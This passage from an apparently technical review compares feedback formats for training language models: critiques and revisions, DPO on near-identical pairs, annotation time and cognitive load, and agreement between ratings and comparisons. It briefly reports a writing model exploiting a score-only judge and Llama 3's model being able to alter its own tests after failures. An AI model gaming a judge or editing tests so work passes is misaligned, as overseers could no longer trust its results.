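About half of the improvement over an even split came from just asking the model for a better summary. The critique added 4.5 points and the selection another 5.2. Even the best revisions failed to fix the main problem more than 40% of the time.

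The researchers then trained GPT-3 to imitate the best revisions. People preferred its summaries to human-written ones 31.3% of the time, compared with 28.9% after training on human-written summaries and 27.3% after training on the unrevised originals. Scheurer and colleagues conclude that revisions are better training data than human summaries. But each figure has a standard error of 1.7 points, so the 2.4-point lead is only about one standard error of the difference. The win rate rose much more, to 50.8%, when a reward model trained on forced choices picked the best of 64 summaries from the model trained on revisions.

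Annotators took an average of 61.5 seconds to compare two summaries, 182.5 seconds to write a critique and 195.5 seconds to write an ideal summary. Writing a critique instead of an ideal summary therefore saved only 13 seconds, but these summaries were at most 48 tokens long and so were quick to rewrite. Critiques would probably save more time with page-long responses.

### Separate teams for critiques and edits

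*HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger NVIDIA project in which one group of annotators wrote critiques and another edited the responses. Each critique had 2 to 10 sentences and began by calling the response not, slightly, partially, mostly or perfectly helpful, so it also contained a rating. Three to five people critiqued each response, and the developers used the three critiques whose ratings agreed most. They didn't send a response for editing if most annotators had called it perfectly helpful, because there was nothing to fix, or not helpful, because the editor would have had to start again. The final dataset has critiques of 81,642 responses and edits of 14,461.

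Early in the project, many editors ignored the critiques and changed whatever they thought needed changing. In one example, a user had typed only "Tourism marriage", and a critic objected that an item about "unique experiences" in the response's list was unnecessary. A good edit removed just that item, while a bad one also deleted an item about the local economy and added a paragraph on marriage law. When the researchers inspected such disagreements, the critics were right much more often than the editors. Wang and colleagues suggest that editors had an incentive to overlook large problems because fixing them took more work, whereas critics could point them out without extra work.

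To detect this, the developers had each editor summarize the changes and asked a language model which critiques the summary addressed. They removed the unaddressed critiques from the training record, leaving an average of 2.3 critiques per edit. They also kept 3,274 cases with both a bad edit and a later good one.

The data was meant to train a critic and an editor that improve another model's answers before the user sees them. The first version of the editor returned the original response unchanged about 30% of the time, even when the critiques named clear faults. Human edits keep most of the original text, so a model that learns by imitation can predict most tokens correctly just by copying. The researchers then trained a reward model on pairs in which a good edit was preferred to either a bad edit or no edit. After reinforcement learning with this reward model, the editor no longer copied.

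They also trained an editor on the same edits without the critiques, which helps show what the critiques contribute. The table compares the two editors before reinforcement learning. The scores are win rates against an older GPT-4 model, as judged by an AI.

| Responses | Arena Hard (difficult prompts) | AlpacaEval (easier prompts) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 85.0 | 57.6 |
| Edited without critiques | 84.5 | 67.4 |
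| Edited with critiques | 86.4 | 64.4 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that critiques help only on difficult prompts. This is plausible because a model can improve an easy answer without advice, but the Arena Hard scores differ by only 1.9 points and have margins of error of about 1.5 points.

A small test with people compared the original responses with the full system's. Of 44 usable prompts, the system's response was better on 16, worse on 7 and about the same on 21. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 9% of the time. The full system also writes several drafts and picks the best with a reward model, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of the critiques.

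The critic model often described a response without suggesting any change. Only about two of the three critiques given to the editor were usable. A developer who wants critiques for revision should therefore ask what to change as well as how good the response is.

The finished responses can also serve as text to imitate. Training on them raised Llama 3.3 70B's Arena Hard score from 62.4 to 88.8. But a stronger model had written the first drafts, and it scored 85.0 without any editing, so much of this gain probably came from imitating the stronger model. Training that model on the same finished responses raised its score only to 88.4.

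### Marking passages and giving reasons

In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) had annotators highlight what they liked and disliked in a response and tick the reasons. A pilot with three annotators produced 20 possible reasons for liking a passage and 19 for disliking one, such as "it's too wordy" or "it credits the wrong source for a claim".

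Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small model, wrote the responses to demanding questions about reviews, news stories, encyclopedia articles and research papers. Four new annotators highlighted passages in both responses of each pair, then chose the better response. The dataset has 277 annotated responses, with 1,303 disliked passages and 145 liked ones. The highlights averaged about 80 words, so annotators mostly marked whole sentences or paragraphs.

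Given all of the annotator's feedback, the same 8B model then fixed the disliked passages in each response one at a time, from beginning to end, and wrote out the whole response after each fix. An automatic check rejected sequences in which a step changed too much. A response with five disliked passages therefore has six versions, and each revision is paired with the version before it. This gave 1,303 stepwise pairs.

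The researchers trained the 8B model on different selections of pairs, and both people and an AI judge compared the results. They reported the outcomes as Elo ratings, where a 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of being preferred.

| Training data | Pairs | Elo, human judges | Difference from the best model, 95% interval | Elo, AI judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1383 | −305 to −71 | 1355 |
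| Ordinary pairs of two responses | 277 | 1465 | −247 to −4 | 1376 |
| Original and first fix | 277 | 1525 | −183 to +52 | 1435 |
| Original and full rewrite | 277 | 1612 | −155 to +52 | 1617 |
| Stepwise pairs, reduced sample | 277 | 1620 | −120 to +105 | 1602 |
| All stepwise pairs | 1,303 | 1634 | | 1629 |

Stepwise pairs led ordinary pairs by 169 points, which means winning about 73% of comparisons. The interval runs from 51% to 81%, so on the human judgements alone the true advantage could be close to zero. The human evaluation was small, with 263 comparisons of seven models on 40 prompts, or about 13 for each pairing of models. The AI judge's 2,898 comparisons on 138 prompts show a much clearer advantage for stepwise pairs over ordinary pairs, with an interval of 207 to 291 points.

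The intermediate steps added little. The full set of stepwise pairs scored 22 points higher than full rewrites, but that gap is far smaller than the uncertainty. Quadrupling the number of stepwise pairs also made almost no difference. A developer can produce a full rewrite in one step.

Annotating two responses this way took 455 seconds on average, compared with 419 seconds for the choice alone. Both times include reading the question, the source document and two long responses, and deciding which response was better. The 36-second difference is therefore the time highlighting adds for someone who already has to compare two responses, not the time a critique would take on its own. The difference seems very small, because two responses received about ten highlights with nearly four reasons each, which leaves less than four seconds per highlight. Highlighting probably replaced some of the thinking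 that annotators would otherwise have done to reach a decision.

CH-Wang and colleagues compare this extra time with the improvement from 1612 to 1634. But full rewrites need the same highlights as stepwise pairs, so the extra time should be compared with the whole improvement over ordinary pairs, from 1465 to 1612 or 1634. They also calculate that the method is more than nine times as fast per pair, since two annotated responses yield about ten pairs instead of one. However, ten pairs made from versions of the same two texts contain much less information than ten separate comparisons, as do the pairs implied by a ranking.

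The experiment has no comparison in which the 8B model rewrote its responses without seeing the highlights. In the summary experiment, rewriting alone produced about half of the improvement, so some of the gain here may also come from rewriting rather than from the annotators' feedback.

### Using critiques to train the judge

Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, use critiques to improve the model that scores responses during training. Their method is intended for tasks that only a few experts can judge, but in their experiments a stronger language model gave all the feedback in place of human experts.

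A weak judge scored the responses of the model in training. To limit the damage from optimising hard against the judge, the researchers paused training at intervals, had the expert critique and score new responses, updated the judge and resumed. They measured success as a share of the improvement from training directly on the expert's scores, which required on the order of 100,000 scores.

| Judge | Short stories by Qwen3-8B | Research plans by Claude Haiku 4.5 |
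|---|---|---|
| No expert critiques | 8% | 39% |
| Critiques turned into instructions or examples for the judge | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer expert judgements | Up to 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Judge trained on the critiques | About 80% with up to 20 times fewer; 100% with 3 times fewer | 100% with 10 times fewer |

Instructions based on the critiques didn't help Haiku, whose own judgement was already fairly good. Training the judge on the critiques worked for both models.

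For the stories, the researchers also trained a judge on the expert's scores alone, using as much data as for the judge that had recovered the full improvement. After each update, the writing model learned to exploit this score-only judge within 200 training steps. A judge trained on critiques without scores did about as well as one trained on the same number of critiques with scores, which suggests that the written reasons contain most of the useful information. However, the score-only judge may have been weaker partly because it produced a number directly, while the other judges wrote an assessment first.

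The smallest successful version started with 3,000 critiques and added 1,500 at each update. At the speed of the summary annotators, whose critiques were about one sentence long, the first 3,000 would take a person about 150 hours. Ye and Benton tested only two tasks and ran each method once or twice.

### Revisions that are not improvements

When a revision is paired with its original, training treats the revision as better, even if no one has checked. The highlighting study made this assumption at every step. In the summary experiment, people did check, and they preferred the original to even the best revisions about 31% of the time. Without that check, training would have rewarded the worse summary in those pairs.

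The simplest check is to show a sample of revisions and originals to other annotators as ordinary forced choices, in random order and without saying which is which. If they prefer the revision in 80 of 100 pairs, the true figure probably lies between 72% and 88%. Some tasks allow an automatic check. Llama 3's developers had the model revise faulty programs using error messages and test results, and kept only the programs that passed every check. About 20% of the solutions were wrong at first and correct after revision. But the model had also written the tests, and after a failure it could change either the program or the tests, so passing didn't guarantee a correct program.

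A fix can also make a response inconsistent. If an editor corrects the sentence about frost in response D but keeps a closing remark that leaves stay green in mild autumns because there is no frost, the revision contradicts itself. CH-Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their intermediate versions may be inconsistent in this way and therefore worse than the originals. An annotator who sees only the changed passage will miss the contradiction, so the check should cover the whole response.

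Training on revisions may also teach a reward model to recognize signs of editing. NVIDIA's editors made responses to coding prompts 35% longer on average, probably by adding comments and handling more cases. A reward model trained on these pairs could score well by preferring the longer response. Models that revise leave other signs, such as an opening line announcing the edited response. To check for this problem, a developer can count how often a simple rule like "choose the longer one" picks the revision. If it does so in far more than half the pairs, the developer should add pairs in which the longer response is worse. Pairing a good edit with a bad edit also helps, because both responses have been edited. In the NVIDIA data, however, the good edits were about 155 characters longer than the bad ones.

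Different annotators object to different things. In the highlighting study, all four annotators worked on the same 100 items. They agreed moderately on which response was better (a kappa of 0.47), but negligibly on exact passages and reasons. CH-Wang and colleagues argue that this isn't real disagreement, since nobody had to mark every fault and annotators might well accept each other's marks. They didn't test this, but a developer can easily do so by showing annotators a colleague's highlights and asking whether each one is fair. If most are, collecting critiques from several people will give a fuller list of faults. If not, the revised responses will depend on which annotator got the task.

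### Why DPO can break down on near-identical pairs

Revised pairs isolate a fault by keeping everything else the same, which can make them unsuitable for DPO. CH-Wang and colleagues report that DPO training on stepwise pairs could degenerate catastrophically. They link such failures to "likelihood displacement", in which training makes the chosen response less probable even though it should favour that response.

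This can happen because the DPO loss depends only on the difference between two log ratios. With β at 0.1, log ratios of 10 for the revision and −10 for the original give an implied reward difference of 2.0 and a loss of 0.13. Log ratios of −20 and −40 give the same loss, but in that case the model has made both responses far less probable and shifted the lost probability to other text that nobody has judged.

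Near-identical pairs push training in that direction. DPO raises the probability of every word in the revision and lowers the probability of every word in the original. Before the edited passage, the two texts are identical and the effects cancel. After it, the words are the same but follow slightly different text, so the effects may not cancel. Suppose both versions of response D go on to say that the leaves turn yellow, and the model gives "yellow" a probability of 0.9 after the corrected sentence and 0.8 after the sentence about frost. The push on a word is proportional to one minus its probability, so the revision pushes "yellow" up by 0.1 and the original pushes it down by 0.2, in relative terms. The two contexts are so alike that the model can hardly change one prediction without changing the other. On balance, "yellow" becomes less likely in both, although it is correct. The same can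 happen to hundreds of later words.

Training also keeps pushing on token probabilities for longer when the edit is small. For an implied reward difference of 2.0, the log ratios must differ by 20. Two unrelated responses of 300 tokens each can reach this if every token's log probability changes by about 0.03. If the revision only replaces five tokens with five others, the log probabilities of those ten tokens must change by an average of about 2. A new token that already has a probability of 0.5 can gain at most 0.7, so most of the change has to come from lowering the probabilities of the old tokens.

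CH-Wang and colleagues tried three alternatives, DPO-Positive and two versions of anchored preference optimization (APO-zero and APO-down). In the formulas below, n is β times the log ratio of the new version and o is β times the log ratio of the old one. The last two columns compare the two cases above, with an illustrative penalty weight λ of 2 for DPO-Positive. A lower loss is better, but losses can only be compared within a row.

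| Method | Loss | New version gains (n = 1, o = −1) | Both versions lose (n = −2, o = −4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −log σ(n − o) | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| DPO-Positive | −log σ(n − o − λ · max(0, −n)) | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| APO-zero | σ(o) − σ(n) | −0.46 | −0.10 |
| APO-down | σ(n) − σ(n − o) | −0.15 | −0.76 |

DPO-Positive adds a penalty when the new version becomes less probable than it was at the start of training. APO-zero separately rewards raising the new version's probability and lowering the old version's, so a wide gap between them can't make up for a drop in both. APO-down favours lowering both probabilities, the old version's more than the new one's, and suits data in which even the chosen response is worse than what the model can already write.

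Surprisingly, APO-down did best on validation data for every kind of revised pair, while DPO did best for ordinary pairs. This may be because the researchers had first trained the model to imitate the full rewrites, and most intermediate versions still contain passages that the annotator disliked. But that doesn't explain why APO-down also did best for pairs with a full rewrite. The paper reports only which loss did best for each kind of pair, so DPO-Positive and APO-zero may have done nearly as well.

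Developers should log the probability of the revised responses separately from the loss, whichever loss they use. If that probability keeps falling while the loss improves, the model is moving towards text that appears in neither version. With DPO, developers can then add an ordinary imitation loss on the revisions, or exclude the words that both versions share from the loss. Another option is to train a reward model on the pairs, since it only has to score the revision higher and doesn't have to make any word less probable.

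## What each format costs in time and mental effort

Developers pay for annotators' time, and tired annotators give worse answers. Cognitive load is the mental effort that a task demands. To judge responses, annotators have to read and remember them, weigh conflicting qualities (such as clarity and completeness), and express their verdict in the required format. Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) write in *DxHF* that when texts are long, annotators may skim, forget part of what they read, or fail to compare every point.

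Each format puts the effort in a different place.

| Format | Responses to remember at once | Who weighs conflicting qualities | Scale to learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Two | Annotator | None |
| Tie or strength grade | Two | Annotator | Where each grade begins |
| Ranking | All of them | Annotator | None |
| Attribute ratings | One, if shown singly | Mostly the developer, through the weights | One for each attribute |
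| Critique | One | Annotator, in choosing what to mention | None, but the annotator has to write |

### How to measure the load

Time is the easiest measure because software can log it, but a fast answer may mean that the format is easy, that the annotator had a strong preference, or that the annotator stopped reading.

Developers can also ask annotators how hard the work was. NASA-TLX, a widely used questionnaire from the 1980s, has people rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance. People use these scales differently from one another, as they do any rating scale, so the same annotators should try each format being compared. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) did this with a simpler five-point questionnaire and interviews.

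Annotators may also say what their employer wants to hear. In *A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons*, Gooding, Werner and Cărbune (2023) gave six in-house annotators a tool for highlighting words. All six called it useful, but according to the logs, one had never used it. The logs also recorded how often annotators changed their top choice, and this frequency was related to how well they agreed with one another. Developers can use such changes as a sign of difficulty that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the tool.

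If annotators become slower or more careless during a session, the format may be tiring them. If they contradict their earlier answers on repeated items more often in one format than in another, that format may be harder, provided the items in both formats were equally close in quality.

### A simple cost model

Suppose an annotator needs 60 seconds to read a response and 15 seconds to decide between two. A separate forced choice then takes 60 + 60 + 15 = 135 seconds, and the six pairs from responses A, B, C and D take 810 seconds. An annotator who ranks all four can read each one once, and five comparisons are always enough to sort four responses, so the ranking takes

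4 × 60 + 5 × 15 = 315 seconds.

Nearly all of the time saved comes from reading less. If one annotator judged all six pairs in a row and remembered every response perfectly, the pairs would take only 330 seconds.

Few people remember four long responses that well. Over the five comparisons, the annotator looks at ten responses, six of them repeats. If the annotator re-reads a fraction f of each repeat, the ranking takes 315 + 360f seconds.

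| Share re-read each time | Time for the ranking | Saving over six separate pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 315 s | 61% |
| Half | 495 s | 39% |
| All | 675 s | 17% |

Tripling the reading time to three minutes hardly changes these percentages by itself, but longer responses reduce the saving because annotators forget more of them and have to reread.

The comparison with six pairs also makes rankings look more efficient than they are, since a ranking of four contains at most about as much information as 3.8 separate choices, as explained earlier, and those would take 513 seconds. On this basis, ranking takes less time only if annotators re-read less than about 55% of a response each time they return to it. If they re-read more, a developer would do better to collect separate pairs, which can also come from different prompts.

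Ratings fit the same model. If each score takes 15 seconds, giving each of the four responses one overall score takes 300 seconds, and giving each five attribute scores takes 540 seconds. When responses are long, extra questions take little time compared with reading, which fits the earlier finding that marking passages added only 9% to the time needed to choose between two long responses.

### Four timing studies

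*To Rate or Not To Rate* (Wolfert, Girard and colleagues, 2021) compared ratings with pairwise comparisons on short videos of an animated character that gestures as it speaks. Its results come from 100 crowdworkers who passed the attention checks. Each judged ten pairs of videos in both formats, and half started with ratings. Each page of the rating task required two scores from 1 to 5, while each page of the comparison task required one choice, which could be "equal".

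The comparison pages took 25 seconds on average and the rating pages 31. Only the comparison pages let people play both videos at once, which may explain some or all of the six-second difference. Comparisons were also more reliable, with a reliability coefficient of 0.77 for the average judgement of 12 people, compared with 0.62 for ratings. Overall, 56% of people preferred comparisons, which is not significantly more than half. Times were about the same in the two halves of the session, but people spent only about nine minutes judging videos, so this is weak evidence about how times would change over a full working day.

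In *How to Evaluate a Summarizer* (Steen and Markert, 2021), crowdworkers either ranked five summaries of a news article or scored each from 1 to 7. Rankings had higher agreement on coherence (Krippendorff's alpha, another chance-corrected measure, was 0.43 against 0.22 for ratings), but ratings had higher agreement on repetition (0.27 against 0.18). Most summaries contained no repetition, so raters could give them all the top score. The ranking task didn't allow ties, so annotators had to invent an order, and some complained that this made the summaries hard to rank.

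Steen and Markert also measured how much working time it took to get average scores for the summarization systems close to those from the full dataset, which is more useful than measuring seconds per answer. Rankings were more efficient for coherence. For repetition, they were less efficient at first but caught up as the researchers added annotations, because ranking took less work overall.

*Decreasing Annotation Burden of Pairwise Comparisons with Human-in-the-Loop Sorting* (Jang, Chang and colleagues, 2022) tested the sorting step of the cost model. Two technicians ordered 50 brain scans by how badly the patient's movement had blurred them. Comparing every pair took 1,225 comparisons, but about 209 were enough when a sorting algorithm chose each pair based on the earlier answers.

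Jang and colleagues report times for one of the two technicians, who spent 3.17 seconds on each comparison when sorting and 1.23 seconds when comparing every pair. Sorting still took less than half as long in total (10.6 minutes against 25.1), and it produced slightly better agreement between the two technicians' orders. The researchers suggest that the technicians hurried when they knew they had 1,225 pairs to compare. Familiarity may also have sped up the full comparison, since each scan appeared 49 times in the full set and only about eight times during sorting.

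Sorting also gives the annotator harder comparisons on average. Any sorting method must compare each item with its neighbour in the final order, because no other comparison can settle which of the two comes first. Those 49 close pairs make up 4% of all possible pairs but 23% of the pairs in the sorting task. In the autumn-leaves example, an annotator who sorts the responses may never compare A with D, but must compare B with C. The 15 seconds in the cost model may therefore be too low for rankings.

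In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (Minni, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), eight people answered ten questions in each of three tasks. Rating one caption took 10.16 seconds on average, comparing two captioned images took 9.45, and comparing two captions for the same image took 9.52. The abstract describes comparisons as faster, but according to the results section, the advantage was not significant. Only four of the eight people were faster at comparing captions for the same image than at rating. Without the slowest rater, who took 18 seconds per rating, the averages for these two tasks would be 9.0 seconds for rating and 9.1 for comparing.

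### Why the results differ

In the gesture study, Wolfert and colleagues measured one comparison against two ratings, while in the caption study, Minni and colleagues measured one comparison against one rating. The next table puts both studies on the same basis by halving the gesture ratings and doubling the caption ratings.

| Material | One rating | Two ratings | One comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
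| Gesture videos | 15.5 s | 31 s | 25 s |
| Image captions | 10.2 s | 20.3 s | 9.5 s |

To find out which of two items is better, an annotator can make one comparison instead of two ratings, which is faster in both studies. Putting four items in order takes four ratings or up to five comparisons. For the videos, four ratings take about 62 seconds and five comparisons take about 125. For the captions, the times are about 41 and 48 seconds. However, ratings may leave some items tied.

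A developer training a model to score captions may be able to treat one comparison as equivalent to one rating. Minni and colleagues trained models on equal numbers of each, and the model trained on comparisons ordered new captions almost as well as the one trained on ratings. However, they derived the comparisons from ratings averaged across several people. Comparisons based on one person's vote would be noisier, so a developer would probably need more of them.

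Minni and colleagues argue that comparisons save more time when the judgement takes more thought, and cite an art study by Bethi and colleagues (2026) in which ratings took 27 seconds and comparisons 10. In the experiment with Chinese paintings described earlier, however, comparisons took longer. Its published totals work out at roughly 34 seconds to give a painting five scores and 42 seconds to compare two paintings on the same five qualities, even though the experts already knew the paintings by the time they compared them. The difficulty of the subject therefore doesn't seem enough to predict which format will be faster.

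### From captions to long responses

All four studies used material that people can take in quickly. A technician can see two brain scans almost at once, and people can watch two videos side by side, but they have to read two essays one after the other.

In the caption study, a comparison required about twice as much reading as a rating but took slightly less time in total, so choosing must have been quicker than scoring by a little more than the time it takes to read one caption. That is plausible when a caption takes three seconds to read. If each response takes a minute to read, choosing would have to be a minute faster than scoring for a comparison to take no longer than a rating, and most people spend less than a minute picking a score. For long responses, a comparison will therefore nearly always take longer than a single rating. It may still take less time than two ratings, because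 the reading is the same and the annotator makes one decision instead of two.

Long responses also give annotators more to remember. A caption usually has one or two points that could be wrong. A long answer may have thirty, and an annotator who finds an error in the second response must go back to see whether the first contains it too. None of the four studies measured this. Their evidence that choosing can be easier than scoring probably applies to long text, but their specific times and percentages do not.

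### Are pairs always easiest?

Researchers often justify comparisons by saying that people find it easier to choose than to score. This seems right when the responses are short and clearly different and the scale has no natural meaning. Few people could say what makes a gesture a 3 for human likeness, but most can say which of two gestures looks more natural. Wolfert and colleagues cite Clark and colleagues (2018), who found that people judged physical strength from photographs 67% faster by comparing than by rating.

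The results on repetition suggest that the claim fails when the responses are nearly equal and the annotator must choose one. It is also doubtful when the criterion is factual and can be checked by reading one response. For example, an annotator who knows that frost doesn't make leaves change colour can mark D as wrong without reading A, B or C.

Even for gestures, people's preferences depended on which format they had used first. Those who started with ratings preferred comparisons, while those who started with comparisons had no clear preference. A developer who lets annotators try the formats in only one order could easily misread their preferences.

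### Interfaces for comparing long responses

A developer can make the question easier to answer without changing it. In DxHF, Shi and colleagues' interface, a language model splits both responses into short claims, each with one piece of information. The claims appear in two lists, with less relevant ones in paler grey. Lines connect similar claims across the lists, and a keyword on each line shows what they have in common. If response D mentions frost in the middle of a long sentence, that claim becomes a separate item in its list. Annotators can return to the full text at any time. They still give an ordinary binary preference at the end, as *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment* (2026) explains, so the developer can train on the answers as usual.

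In a test of DxHF, 160 crowdworkers each made five comparisons with it and five with plain text. An answer counted as correct if it matched the choice recorded in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of human preferences.

| | Plain text | DxHF |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the recorded choice | 61.6% | 66.3% |
| Average time per comparison | | 18 s longer |

The accuracy gain rose to 6.4 percentage points when the researchers excluded answers given with complete certainty. DxHF made people more accurate but not faster. Some participants said it helped them notice subtle differences, while others found the extra information distracting, especially for simple questions.

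DxHF could still save money despite the extra 18 seconds. If every pair had the average accuracy, the formula given earlier for forced choices implies that reaching a clear majority would take about 68 votes with plain text and 32 with DxHF. DxHF would then save money if a plain comparison took more than about 17 seconds. But the accuracy gain is uncertain (p = 0.03) and could be much smaller.

The responses were also not very long. The researchers chose pairs with at least five sentences per response and similar lengths, and removed questions that required specialist knowledge. DxHF might help more with page-length answers because people remember less of the text, or it might produce so many claims that the lists also become hard to read. Shi and colleagues say that the design doesn't suit judgements of tone, style or overall coherence, which depend on the whole text. The grey text is another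 risk because it reflects how relevant a claim is to the question, so a false or dangerous aside may be the easiest claim to overlook.

Kompatscher and colleagues designed an interface that gets several preferences from one answer. It arranges clips of a simulated robot in a tree, with similar movements close together. The user picks two groups of clips and says which group is better. Ten people who worked with reinforcement learning used this interface and an ordinary pairwise one for 21 minutes each, after half an hour of training.

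Participants gave 86.7% more preferences in the same time with groups, and had a slightly lower error rate (10.8% against 12.8%). They rated the group interface as more efficient but harder to use. One participant said that it allowed more comparisons but was "more cognitively demanding". An interface can therefore save time while increasing mental effort.

Counting preferences also overstates the gain, as it does with pairs read off a ranking. In simulations where an algorithm chose the groups, preferences from group comparisons trained worse robots than the same number from ordinary pairs. The group method worked better when the simulated user picked the groups, but its lead over ordinary pairs was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). Kompatscher and colleagues doubt that their design would scale to language models. People can see at a glance that five robots have fallen over, but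 they would have to read five essays to judge them as a group.

The highlighting tool in the study by Gooding and colleagues was also meant to make comparisons easier. When an annotator selects a word, the tool marks it everywhere in the article and the five summaries, so the annotator can check more quickly what each summary covers. Annotators had picked only the best summary with the old interface, but they ranked as many of the top summaries as they liked with the new one. They took longer with the new interface, and the average kappa for their choice of the best summary fell from 0.59 to 0.46.

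This doesn't show that highlighting lowers agreement, because the task changed along with the interface, and the annotators had used the old version for six months. In the last 100 annotations with the new interface, kappa recovered to 0.52. Developers testing a new interface should therefore keep the question the same and let annotators get used to the tool before measuring its effect.

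## Whether ratings and comparisons of the same responses agree

Converting ratings into pairs is safe only if direct comparisons of the same responses would give the same preferences. Survey researchers tested a version of this assumption decades before anyone collected preference data for language models.

### Rankings and ratings in surveys

*The measurement of values in surveys* (Alwin and Krosnick, 1985) compared rankings and ratings of qualities that people value. The two formats put the qualities in a similar order on average, but differences between individuals were structured differently in each.

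*The Measurement of Values for Children* reports the same experiment in more detail. The 1980 General Social Survey, a large American survey, asked about 13 qualities a child might have, such as honesty, obedience and curiosity. Some respondents picked the three most desirable qualities and the three least important, then the single most desirable and the single least important. Others rated the importance of each quality from 1 to 5. Among 973 parents, the average rankings and average ratings had a rank correlation of 0.966, and honesty came first in both.

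Parents who ranked obedience and good manners high tended to rank good judgement and curiosity low. A ranking forces some of this opposition, because one quality can move up only if another moves down. Parents who rated obedience as important also tended to rate curiosity as important, probably because some rated nearly everything that way. Parents' education, occupation, income, race and religion explained 44% of the variation in how far they favoured independence over obedience when it was measured by rankings, but only 27% when it was measured by ratings. The report therefore leans towards rankings for measuring values. Maio, Roese and colleagues (1996), in *Rankings, ratings and the measurement of values*, argue that ratings are more valid, so survey research didn't settle the matter.

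Each parent answered in only one format, so the experiment can't show whether one person's ratings and rankings agree. According to the report, earlier studies had found that an individual's ratings and rankings agree much less than the averages do, mainly because ratings allow ties. A developer who compares two finished models by averaging many judgements may therefore get the same winner from either format, but a reward model trains on individual judgements, where the formats can disagree far more often.

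### The study that found 60% disagreement

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, tested this with 500 pairs of responses from Alpaca-7B, a small early assistant model. Thirteen crowdworkers scored responses one at a time from 1 to 7. Another thirteen compared the pairs and could answer "equal". Four people judged every item in each format, and the researchers pooled the answers of three of them. They then converted the ratings into preferences and checked them against the comparisons:

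| Result from ratings | Comparison: equal | Comparison: first better | Comparison: second better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% |
| First better | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| Second better | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% |

The paper emphasizes that ratings and comparisons disagree about 60% of the time, but the table shows that most of these disagreements are mild. In 45.0% of pairs, one format gives a tie and the other a preference, while in only 14.2% do the two formats name opposite winners. When both name a winner, they name the same one 66% of the time. Overall agreement, at 40.6%, is still low. Chance alone would produce about 33% with these answer frequencies, so kappa is only about 0.11.

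Some of the ties may come from the pooling. In another part of the study, the researchers averaged three ratings and rounded to a whole number. If they did the same here, averages of 4.67 and 5.33 both became 5 and counted as a tie, while 5.33 and 5.67 became 5 and 6 and counted as a preference, although the second difference is smaller.

The larger problem is that the ratings and comparisons came from different people, so the 60% includes ordinary disagreement between annotators. Bansal and colleagues also measured how well one annotator's comparisons matched the pooled comparisons of three others. They found 62.7% agreement, giving full credit for a match and half credit when only one side called a tie. Scored the same way, agreement between ratings and comparisons is 40.6 + 45.0/2 = 63.1%. Agreement across formats was therefore no lower than agreement between annotators using the same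 format. But a pooled judgement should be more reliable than one person's, so the two figures aren't exactly comparable, and the format may still have had some effect.

Annotator error would cause some disagreement even if format had no effect. Suppose each annotator has a 70% chance of choosing the better response. A majority of three is then right 78% of the time, and two groups of three would name the same winner only 66% of the time, even if both answered the same question. The two formats also agreed 66% of the time when both named a winner.

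Bansal and colleagues tried a third format, in which annotators saw both responses together and scored each from 1 to 7. These scores disagreed with the separate scores on 58% of 500 pairs. Both formats asked for scores, so the difference between scoring and choosing can't explain the disagreement. Bansal and colleagues suggest that annotators look at different qualities when they see responses side by side, but random variation could produce a similar rate of disagreement.

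The two formats also produced different winners more often on close pairs. Ratings differed by an average of 1.58 points when the winners matched and 1.28 when they didn't. Random errors are most likely to change the result on close pairs, and annotators may also judge these pairs by whichever quality each format brings to mind.

The written explanations contain some signs of this second effect. In one task, the model had to write a fill-in-the-blank question of 15 to 30 words about two people, using the word "peeling". Both responses broke the rules, but the second broke more, so raters gave it an average of about 2 and the first about 4. Two of the three people who compared the responses still preferred the second, and one explained that it turned the task into a riddle while the first was boring. The raters checked each response against the instructions, while the people comparing also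 noticed which was more interesting. The paper's abstract describes the opposite pattern, with raters favouring denser responses and people who compared favouring accuracy, so such examples don't establish a general rule.

GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, judged about 42,000 pairs in both formats. Its ratings and comparisons agreed on 42% of them, with a kappa of only 0.06. The comparison prompt offered no tie option. Bansal and colleagues recorded a tie when GPT-3.5 changed its choice after they swapped the order of the responses, which happened in 47% of comparisons. They describe these ties as hedging, but the ties show that the model was sensitive to order, not that it judged the responses equal. Agreement between formats rose to 50% when GPT-4 was the judge.

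### Evaluation in the same format as training

Bansal and colleagues have better evidence of a format effect from training two reward models, one on GPT-3.5's ratings and the other on its comparisons. Each reward model picked the best of 64 Alpaca responses to each of 553 new prompts. People then judged these picks against an older OpenAI model's responses.

When people compared responses, those chosen by the reward model trained on comparisons won 45.1% of the time, and those chosen by the model trained on ratings won 39.2%. This advantage disappeared when people rated responses instead. The table shows the comparison-trained model's lead, in percentage points, in this experiment and in three variations that used GPT-3.5 as the evaluator.

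| Experiment | Evaluated with comparisons | Evaluated with ratings |
|---|---|---|
| People as evaluators | +5.9 | −0.7 |
| Smaller reward models | +3.4 | −5.7 |
| Smaller reward models, ratings converted to pairs | +2.3 | −4.0 |
| Alpaca trained further on the chosen responses | +1.3 | −1.0 |

Each win rate has a standard error of about two points, so many of these leads could be due to chance. But the model trained in the same format as the evaluation had the higher win rate in every case, which random disagreement between annotators wouldn't explain. The third row also shows that the pattern doesn't depend on using a different loss for each format.

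In the three variations, GPT-3.5 evaluated models trained on its own labels. Any bias that appears only when it gives scores, such as rewarding a certain tone, would favour the model trained on its scores. The human evaluators, who hadn't supplied the training labels, favoured the model trained on comparisons when they compared responses, but their ratings showed no meaningful difference between the models. A developer who wants to know which format trains the better model should therefore evaluate the results in both formats. The comparison training set cost $600 and the ratings training set cost $150.

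### Much closer agreement in HelpSteer2

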